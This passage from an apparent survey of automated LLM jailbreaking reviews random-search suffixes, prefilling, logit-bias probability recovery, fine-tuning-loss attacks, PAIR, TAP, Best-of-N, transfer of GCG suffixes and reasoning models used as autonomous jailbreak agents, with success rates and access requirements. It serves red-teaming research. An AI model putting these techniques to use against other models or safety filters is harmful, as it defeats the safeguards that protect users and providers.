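*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses a much simpler search. The prompt template is written by hand, sometimes adapted to the target model, and followed by a 25-token suffix. At each step, the algorithm changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix. It keeps the change if it raises the log-probability of one agreeable word at the start of the reply. A run takes up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts.

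This method requires much less access than genetic AutoDAN because the attacker reads one probability per query instead of the probability of a whole sentence. Many services list only the few most likely tokens at each position, which is enough if the agreeable word is among them. A template that already makes agreement plausible probably helps get the word onto that list.

For the harder targets, Andriushchenko and colleagues added self-transfer, their term for starting the search on a difficult request from a suffix that had worked on an easy one. This made the search faster and more successful on many models.

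They report a 100% success rate on every model they attacked with this toolkit, including Llama 2 at three sizes and GPT-4o, on 50 requests from AdvBench with GPT-4 as the judge. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template reached 100% without any search. The basic form of RAILS, which has no template, reached only 42% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The studies differ in their requests, judges and budgets, but the gap suggests that much of the toolkit's strength comes from the template, the reused suffixes and the restarts rather than from random search alone.

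### Writing the start of the reply

Callers could not get output probabilities from Anthropic's Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on them. For most of these models they instead used prefilling, an interface feature that let the caller write the first words of the model's reply and had the model continue from there.

Every method described so far searches for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely. Prefilling needs no search because the attacker supplies the opening. Combined with a hand-written template, it succeeded on all 50 requests against Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also scored 100% on Claude 2.1, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the judge had wrongly accepted several replies. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they reused a prompt from another model.

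Prefilling concerns what the attacker can write, not what the attacker can learn, so it falls outside the scale from weights to outcomes. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can prefill, and a developer with an account may be able to. A visitor to a chat website normally cannot, and neither can someone who plants text in a web page for an agent to read. A result that depends on prefilling therefore provides little evidence about indirect prompt injection, even if the attacker in the experiment saw only text.

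### Local models as a filter

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist candidates, and an attacker with score access can obtain their exact losses through queries. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces Greedy Coordinate Query, which replaces the gradient shortlist with a ranking by a local proxy model. In the main experiment, the proxy scored 8,192 candidates per step, and the attack sent only the best 32 to the target.

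The attacker needs a local proxy model and access to the target's scores, but not the target's weights. The proxy can be a poor match for the target because the target's scores correct the proxy's mistakes. With Vicuna 13B as the proxy, the method made Vicuna 7B produce an exact harmful text in 38.8% of cases. Strings that GCG built using only Vicuna 13B had a 0% success rate when used unchanged on Vicuna 7B.

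Hayase and colleagues also adapted genetic AutoDAN to make Vicuna 7B produce exact texts. One version produced one of the 574 texts and the other produced none, although their prompts were more than three times as long. Genetic AutoDAN had a smaller query budget, but the result suggests that fluent prompts that get a model to agree give little control over its exact words.

Greedy Coordinate Query got GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a commercial model of the time, to output 79.6% of the 574 target texts for at most ten cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. Much of this success depended on the starting prompt. The researchers started from a prompt that repeated the target text, which worked for 28% of the texts before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, only two of 20 attempts succeeded. The model's answers varied between identical queries, and about 90% of the prompts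 worked again on a second try.

Hayase and colleagues then removed the proxy. The resulting search picks the most promising position in the string and tries random tokens there. On Vicuna 7B, it still needed about 30% fewer queries than the original GCG, because concentrating on one position saved more queries than the gradient had.

They also ran this proxy-free search against OpenAI's content-moderation service, which classified text and returned a score for each category of harm. After 2,000 requests, they found a single suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful texts past the classifier. About a third of the full collection passed without any suffix. Attackers can thus use a public safety filter's fine-grained scores to guide their search, just as they use a chat model's output probabilities.

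### Probabilities that the interface leaves out

PAL, a method by Sitawarin and colleagues, similarly combines a proxy model with a target. It takes gradients from the proxy, filters the candidate prompts by the proxy's loss and sends the remaining ones to the target. It can also train the proxy on the target's replies during the attack, to make the proxy more like the target.

They had to solve a practical problem first. OpenAI's interface returned the five most likely tokens at each position, and the first word of an agreement was often not among them. The interface also had a setting called logit bias, which adds a constant b to a chosen token's raw score. Developers use it to encourage or suppress particular words. Sitawarin and colleagues queried the model once without the bias and once with it, and recovered the hidden probability of a token v from the difference:

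log p(v) = log p(top) + [log p′(v) − log p′(top)] − b

Here "top" is the most likely token in the query without bias, and p′ marks probabilities with the bias applied. The bias multiplies the odds of v against "top" by e^b, so subtracting b from the log odds undoes it. Suppose "top" has a probability of 90% without bias, and a bias of 10 makes v four times as likely as "top". The true probability of v is then 0.9 × 4 / e^10, or about 0.016%.

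With at most 25,000 queries per request, PAL got harmful answers to 84% of 50 requests from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% from a newer one, based on the researchers' own reading of the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to attack, and PAL reached 48% on it. A variant that replaced tokens at random, without the proxy, reached 26% on the same model, so the proxy's guidance helped considerably.

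In the same paper, Sitawarin and colleagues also tested whether the target's own gradient helps, by improving GCG in several ways and then removing the gradient. After 1,000 steps, the improved version made Llama 2 produce the exact target opening for 94% of requests with the gradient and 78% without it, compared with 56% for the original GCG. One improvement let the target text begin with a space, as Llama 2's replies normally do. This change alone raised the original GCG from 56% to 76%, so such details can matter more than the choice of search algorithm.

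Only six of the 37 successful attacks on the newer GPT-3.5 made the model use the exact opening the search targeted. In the others, the model agreed in different words or went straight to the harmful content. A prompt can therefore succeed even when the target opening has a low probability. The model can also refuse when that probability is high.

### Training loss as a score

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further, on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The service reports the training loss, which measures how far the model was from producing each desired output. Labunets and colleagues realised that this amounts to score access. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model. If the customer sets it close to zero, the model barely changes, so the reported loss measures how far the original model is from producing any output the customer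 chooses for a given input.

They tested this on Google's Gemini service, where the loss seemed to follow the formula

reported loss = K(prompt) − log P(y | prompt)

GCG minimises the second term. K is unknown and depends on the prompt, which the search keeps changing, so one candidate can look better than another only because its K is lower. The service also shuffled the losses it returned, but it shuffled them the same way every time, so the researchers could largely undo this. The resulting signal was noisy, but when they used it to choose among ten candidates, they usually picked one of the best few.

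The attack surrounds a hand-written injected instruction with 40 tokens that the search controls. Labunets and colleagues used 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark by Meta, in which a document contains an instruction meant to override the user's question. A judge model counted an attack as successful only if the reply followed the injected instruction and did not mention anything odd. As a control, the researchers ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

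| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written injection, unchanged | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search with training loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The training loss accounts for a little over half of the improvement. The rest appears even when the search has no guidance, probably because the researchers tested the string from each of 45 rounds on the target and reported the best one for each example. An attacker with text-only access could do the same.

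All the attacks together cost less than $10, because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time. Each example took about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attacker needs a developer account for the same model that the victim's agent uses, but no access to the agent itself. But each search included the developer's instructions and the user's exact question, which someone who plants text in a document would often have to guess. Google had earlier reported success rates of 0–9% for universal strings against Gemini 1.5 Flash, using a genetic algorithm, internal access and 15 million queries. Tailoring each string to a single known prompt probably explains part of the gap, though the tasks also differed.

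### What providers still expose

Most of these attacks used features that providers had built for ordinary customers, and providers have since narrowed several of them.

| Feature | Attack that needs it | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for text the caller supplies | Genetic AutoDAN | OpenAI removed them around September 2023 |
| Most likely tokens, shifted by logit bias | PAL, Greedy Coordinate Query | OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the list in March 2024 |
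| Most likely tokens | Random search | Many services still return them |
| Prefilling | Template with a supplied opening | Newer Claude models reject it |
| Training loss at a tiny learning rate | Fine-tuning attack | OpenAI and Google set higher minimums in 2025 |

Researchers disagree about how much the March 2024 change achieved. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that it made PAL and Greedy Coordinate Query ineffective. Hayase and colleagues note that in May 2024 a slower and much more expensive procedure could still recover the hidden probabilities. Since these attacks already required thousands of queries, the higher price may make them impractical for most attackers.

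APIs still fairly often return probabilities for the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned between five and 20 log-probabilities per token. These included all the xAI models on offer, several OpenAI models, such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open models. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini API did not return log-probabilities, while Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, did. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found that commercial services often limit these to the top 20 tokens or fewer.

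Labunets and colleagues consider such short lists of probabilities too little to guide a search effectively. But that depends on the search method, since Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only one visible probability in their 2024 results on GPT-4o. Their result does not show that the approach works on 2026 models.

Anthropic is phasing out prefilling, in which the caller supplies the start of the reply, from Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return an error when a caller tries it, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can do so too. Anthropic gives no reason in the Haiku 5.5 entry, so the change may be unrelated to jailbreaks. Open models are unaffected because whoever runs the model controls the whole text.

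Google changed its fine-tuning service in April 2025, after Labunets and colleagues reported the attack. It raised the minimum learning rate, so customers can no longer leave the model practically unchanged. It also required batches of at least four examples, so a reported loss no longer belongs to a single input. OpenAI had begun enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers reported anything to it. Labunets and colleagues found that not all other vendors' settings ruled out the attack at the time, though those settings may have changed since.

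### What the restrictions cost

Log-probabilities let outsiders check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, request a single token in reply and compare the average log-probabilities over time. In their tests on open models, this method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the text of replies. If a service withholds log-probabilities, its customers have to use the more expensive text-based methods or trust the provider to disclose changes.

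Limiting access to log-probabilities also hinders research. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) could not include Gemini in its comparison because Gemini's interface returned no log-probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* describes a watermark detector meant to identify text from a particular model. The detector uses the 40 most likely tokens, twice the number many services provide.

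Developers had used prefilling to make a model answer in a fixed format, such as by writing the first characters of a data record. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had dropped the feature without a deprecation period, and that its suggested replacements meant rewriting code wherever a prefill appeared. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described a coding tool that failed partway through long sessions because it sent Claude a conversation ending with the model's own message. The tool had used 130 credits without producing anything useful.

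Limits on fine-tuning settings also affect customers who aren't attackers. Low learning rates often make training more stable, and the right value depends on the size of the dataset. Labunets and colleagues therefore doubt that such limits are a good general remedy, although Google's limits did block their attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues similarly judged that removing log-probabilities and logit bias altogether would be a simple defence against their own attack, but would make the interface much less useful. It also would not stop attackers who guide their search by the text of the replies.

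## Search guided only by the model's replies

With text-only access, an attacker has trouble telling which of two failed prompts came closer to working. If one prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing an agreeable opening and another has a 0.2% chance, the second is better, but the model will almost always refuse both. Instead of this probability, some researchers use the reply's similarity to a desired text, and others use a grade from a judge model. Another approach is to try many prompts without a graded score.

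### Similarity to a desired reply

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used a genetic algorithm, as genetic AutoDAN does, but scored the replies themselves. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The fitness of a suffix is the average, over 50 harmful requests, of

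cos(E(r), E(y))

where r is the target's reply, y is a short agreeable opening, and E is the embedding model. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A hesitant reply can score higher than a flat refusal, so the search has something to climb. Genetic AutoDAN uses the probability of y instead.

The search starts from random tokens rather than a hand-written jailbreak and produces one unreadable suffix for all requests. It runs for 100 generations of 10 to 30 suffixes each, which takes 50,000 to 150,000 queries. On held-out requests, the average success rate was 94.0–95.5% for Vicuna-7B and 97.8–98.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, depending on the embedding model.

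The Llama 2 result is better than the 84% that GCG's universal suffix reached with full access to the weights, but the test was lenient. A reply counted as a success if it began with the desired opening and contained none of five refusal phrases. Lapid and colleagues had also set the models up to begin with that opening whenever they had the answer. Even without a suffix, 16.3% of Llama 2's replies passed. One of the example replies begins with an offer to explain how to poison a water supply, then describes a treatment for plant pests.

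### An attacker model and a judge

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It uses a second language model to write the prompts:

1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a prompt, along with a note on how it improves on the previous one.
2. The target replies.
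3. A judge model decides whether the reply fulfils the request.
4. If it does not, the prompt, reply and verdict go into the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model tries again.

The attacker model can use the wording of a refusal, whereas a similarity score reduces the refusal to one number. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones.

PAIR runs 30 such conversations per request, each with at most three attempts, for a maximum of 90 queries. Chao and colleagues chose many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second attempt, and in conversations of more than 50 attempts the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's success thus comes from the variety of its first guesses. The hand-written example prompts in the attacker model's instructions also help, and removing them lowered success on Vicuna-13B from 93% to 76%.

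The main test of PAIR used 100 requests, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. PAIR succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% against a January 2024 version of GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and none against Claude 2.1. Successful attacks took an average of 10 to 56 queries, depending on the target, while GCG used about 256,000. Finding a jailbreak for Vicuna took about half a minute and cost three cents.

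*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt still in play. An evaluator model discards variations that are no longer requests for the original information before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator grades the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten prompts with the highest-graded answers go into the next round. The search lasts at most ten rounds.

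The table shows their results on 50 requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. Query counts are averages per request.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries | TAP: success | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
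| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024. PAIR's figures differ from those in its own paper, which used a different attacker model, a different judge, different requests and some different model versions.

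Mehrotra and colleagues removed each addition separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Removing the off-topic check lowered the success rate from 84% to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. If a round produces more than ten off-topic prompts and there is no check, those prompts can fill every place in the next round.

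### Learning from earlier attempts

PAIR and TAP start afresh with every request. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory. The method searches the log of past attempts for pairs in which the second prompt scored higher than the first. It then uses a language model to describe what changed and stores the description in a library as a named strategy.

The method files each entry under an embedding of the reply that came before the improvement. When the target gives a new reply, the method finds the most similar stored replies and gives the attacker model the strategies that raised the score after them. If the stored strategies had little effect, it tells the attacker model to avoid them and find something else.

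With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and averaged 57.7% over eight models, compared with 33.1% for the best competing method. With the smaller Gemma-7B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1. The answers were also less useful than one would expect from the success rates, averaging about 0.25 on StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with the harmful request.

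Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.72 queries per success, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. This average excludes failed attempts and the queries used to build the library. The main building stage made five passes over 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass, for a maximum of 300,000 attempts. The final test used the same 400 requests, although success fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

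In this comparison, TAP reached 35.8% on GPT-4 Turbo, while Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 84% on the same version of the model. The two papers used different requests, attacker models and judges, and those choices evidently affect the results as much as the algorithm does.

Reinforcement learning stores the experience in the attacker model's weights. The attacker model writes prompts, receives a reward for each, and is trained to make the better-rewarded ones more likely. Nasr and colleagues used a training algorithm called GRPO in their attacks on defences. GRPO compares prompts within a group:

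advantage of prompt i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If four prompts receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the attacker model more likely to produce the last one. If all four receive a 1, every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs either occasional successes or a judge that gives different scores to different failures.

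*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) found that success rate and efficiency rose throughout training, and that a version without the warm-up stage produced less varied prompts. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that succeed against much larger models. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker for a different goal, making models answer questions wrongly. The trained attacker consistently did more damage than the same attacker without training, and beat a strong optimisation method in four of six settings. This is evidence that an attacker can learn from a target without its gradients, but the study did not test refusals.

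### Many tries without a graded score

Best-of-N sampling needs no attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the characters of a request, such as capitalising some letters, and sent it to the target. They repeated this until a judge rated a reply a success or they reached N tries. The search uses each reply only to tell whether the attempt succeeded, as do some of the injection attacks that Wang and colleagues reviewed.

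With up to 10,000 tries per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of 159 requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Making each request once, unchanged, had worked for 0.6% of them on Claude and none on Gemini. The first 100 tries, which cost $9 on GPT-4o, were enough for 50% of requests on that model and 41% on Claude. The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, which a developer can do through the programming interface.

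After 500 tries on three models, the random changes had produced between 3.5 and 22 times as many successes as resending the original request. But a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so the search often succeeds by chance with a prompt that usually fails.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b depend on the model. A curve through the two Claude figures above, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, gives about 62% at 1,000 and 88% at 100,000, so each tenfold increase in tries adds less than the last. In the paper, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries on text predicted the result at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

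A single request with a fixed chance of success per try would follow the steeper formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^K. The average over many requests rises more slowly because the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain. Whether this slower rise follows a power law is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law. Growth appears to speed up at large N, but the paper attributes this to the limited size of the datasets. Forecasts far beyond the measured range, such as the 88% above, are therefore doubtful.

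A large number of tries (N) also means little if the tries are all alike. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeatedly sending the same prompt to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one try. It recommends reporting how many distinct replies the N tries produced.

### How capable the attacker model must be

PAIR and its successors rely on the skill of an attacker model instead of access to the target's weights. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much skill that takes. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 50 requests with up to 25 tries each, and kept the best attack for each pair. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

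Stronger models were better attackers and harder targets. For most targets, success depended on the gap δ between the two scores:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k × δ + c

The function logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a straight line in these units becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages. The median fit has k = 1.73 and c = −0.79, which gives these predictions:

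| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |

The curve fitted to Qwen2.5, a family of open models, also predicted success on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI quite well, although all of these were more capable than any attacker in the study. Four early Llama models did not fit the curve. They resisted much stronger attackers, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. This may explain why PAIR and TAP did so badly on Llama 2. A new open model can thus raise the risk to systems already in use, while an attacker who keeps the same model succeeds less often as targets improve. A weak model trained specifically to attack may do better than expected from its test score, but such attackers have often worked poorly on newer targets.

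Models with safety training often refuse to write jailbreaks, so Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker models on nearly 1,500 harmful examples to remove the refusals. This requires the attacker model's weights, or at least a permissive fine-tuning service, even though the attack needs only text from the target. Chao and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than two open models. Its success rate against Vicuna was 69%, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for the much smaller Vicuna itself. They suspected that this was due to GPT-3.5's safety training and the difficulty of making it follow the required format.

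By 2025, some commercial models would carry out jailbreak attacks on other models without fine-tuning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a set of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and an attacker can use this step to plan because its reasoning is hidden from the target. Unlike in PAIR, the targets received the whole conversation, and the attackers could approach the harmful request gradually.

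The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest harm score in at least one conversation, out of 36 combinations of attacker and target. The results for individual models differ enormously:

| Attacker, against any target | Success | Target, against any attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.00% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | GPT-4o | 61.43% |
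| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

The right-hand column shows four of the nine targets. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figure is two requests out of 70. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no model gave the most harmful kind of answer to more than 4.28% of them. These direct requests had far fewer chances to succeed than four attackers with ten turns each, so the control does not isolate the effect of persuasion.

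Qwen3's failure shows that general ability is not enough to make a model an effective attacker. It often told the target what tactics it was about to use, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 was effective, but after a success it sometimes recognised what had happened, cited safety concerns and withdrew.

### When the judge is wrong

Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 counted 16% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, counted 7% of the failures as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard to avoid false positives, so PAIR's published success rates may be too low. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 both to guide the search and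 to count successes in their main table, although they report similar results from human labels.

False positives are especially harmful when the search stops at the first reply the judge accepts. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 requests up to 30 times, and each try has a 1% chance of real success. One judge makes no mistakes, while another recognises every success but also accepts 5% of failures at random.

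| Out of 100 requests | Perfect judge | Judge with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successes | 26 | 84 |
| Real successes | 26 | 14 |
| Searches stopped by a false positive | 0 | 70 |

The faulty judge accepts about 6% of all tries, and only one in six of those is a real success. The reported success rate more than triples, while the real one falls by almost half because false positives end many searches early. Checking the accepted replies by hand would correct the reported rate but would not recover the successes those searches missed. Hughes and colleagues had this problem with Best-of-N. After they reviewed every reply the judge had accepted, success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off at large N, partly because false positives had stopped some searches.

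A judge that grades replies can also send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose the search keeps ten of 40 prompts, and four of the 40 have made real progress. If the judge gives those four the same high grade as 12 others that drew wordy but harmless replies, only two or three of the four will be kept on average. The next round will then consist mostly of variations on prompts that had made no progress.

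A judge's errors are less random in practice than in these examples. With independent false positives at 7%, a search of 90 tries would almost always report a success, yet PAIR reported no successes on Claude 2.1 across 100 requests. Judges presumably recognise a plain refusal and make most of their mistakes on ambiguous replies, so evasive models will look more vulnerable than models that refuse outright.

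A better judge may not make the search itself much stronger. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and a series of judges, and had a separate classifier check every prompt. The share of requests with at least one success in 25 tries hardly changed from judge to judge. Stronger judges only helped to pick the best of the 25 prompts, which fits the earlier finding that PAIR depends more on fresh guesses than on refinement. An attacker can read 25 replies without a judge, but Best-of-N may produce 10,000 for a single request, which is too many to read.

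Using several judges does not settle what counts as success either, because judges can disagree. Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, but the average Cohen's kappa was only 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two judges always agree.

### Queries and accounts

All these searches send the target harmful requests, most of which fail. A commercial provider can see these requests and may close the account. Success rates measured over a full query budget therefore apply only if the account stays open until the search ends.

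The number of queries then matters far more than their price. If each suspicious query had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the account closed, the account would have a 97% chance of staying open through 30 queries, about what TAP needed per request on GPT-4. That chance would fall to 37% for 1,000 queries and to less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. The real risk per query is unknown and surely varies between providers, but Best-of-N at its full budget and the genetic search of Lapid and colleagues are much more exposed to it than PAIR or TAP. Lapid and colleagues tested only open models, which an attacker can query on private hardware without an account.

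## Transfer: prompts built on one model and used on another

An attacker who builds a prompt on a surrogate model can make thousands of failed attempts before sending anything to the target, so the search cannot get the attacker's account banned.

A transfer attack needs very little access to the target, but it only works if the two models react to the prompt in much the same way. In the earlier notation, the attacker searches for a text a that makes P(y | C(f, a)) high on the surrogate. The same text must also make P(y | C(f′, a)) high on the target, which the attacker cannot check during the search and so has to assume a great deal about the target. The fixed part changes from f to f′ because the target has its own instructions and prompt format. The target may also split the text into different tokens.

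### GCG against commercial chatbots in 2023

Zou and colleagues prepared three suffixes with GCG, their gradient-guided token search. They optimised two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and the third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 requests. GCG combines models by adding up their gradients token by token, which is straightforward only if the models share a vocabulary.

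They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests:

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an agreeable opening phrase | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
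| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper also gives other figures for the same experiment. Its introduction reports "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later passage reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The table above uses the paper's detailed results.

Adding Guanaco to the surrogates greatly increased success on Claude Instant 1 but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification. Zou and colleagues informed the companies before publication and expected their examples to stop working, so these rates apply only to the models as they were in mid-2023.

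### Counting any success among several suffixes

For the last row, the researchers tried the three suffixes and the joined version on each request until one worked. This raises the success rate less when the suffixes succeed on the same requests. Four suffixes that each work on 30% of requests would together succeed on 30% if they all worked on the same requests, and on 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, if their successes were independent. On GPT-4, the best single suffix reached 34.5% and all four together reached 46.9%, so their successes must have overlapped considerably.

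The 66.0% figure for PaLM 2 is not comparable with the other models' rates, because the researchers sampled eight replies from PaLM 2 for each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. With four prompts, this gave the attack up to 32 chances per request.

Counting an attack as successful if any of several prompts works is reasonable when the attacker can type them all into a chatbot and read the answers. An attacker who plants text in a web page may have to choose one string in advance, so the single-suffix rows better estimate that attacker's chances.

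### Why a longer search can transfer worse

Zou and colleagues found that optimizing a suffix further on the surrogates improves its success on the targets only up to a point. During the search on four models, success on the targets rose in the first half of the run while the loss on the surrogates fell steeply. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the targets began to decline.

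They interpret this as overfitting. Early changes to a suffix presumably exploit weaknesses that many models share, while later ones exploit details of the particular surrogates. The attacker cannot detect this from the surrogates' loss, which does not get worse when the suffix stops transferring.

*JailBound* (2026) reports a more recent result that suggests the same problem. It built prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and compared those from the most aggressive optima on that model with those from states it rated as highly safety-sensitive. The safety-sensitive prompts transferred better to every target reported. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, they succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the others. *JailBound* suggests that the others may have overfit to Qwen2.5-14B.

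### Readable prompts compared with GCG strings

If overfitting is the trouble, prompts made of ordinary sentences might transfer better, since they leave less room for exploiting one model's quirks. Liu and colleagues tested this with genetic AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts using a model's output probabilities. They built a prompt for each of 520 requests on one model and tried it on another, counting successes by keyword matching:

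| Built on | Used on | GCG | Genetic AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | 11.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Guanaco-7B | 11.5% | 73.1% |
| Guanaco-7B | Vicuna-7B | 14.0% | 73.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | 13.7% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.3% | 6.4% |

Genetic AutoDAN did better than GCG on every pair, and the gap is far too large for the keyword test to explain. When a language model judged the replies instead, prompts built on Vicuna succeeded against Guanaco 12.7% of the time with GCG and 67.1% with AutoDAN. Liu and colleagues speculate that GCG overfits because it follows one model's gradients, while readable prompts exploit flaws that language models share.

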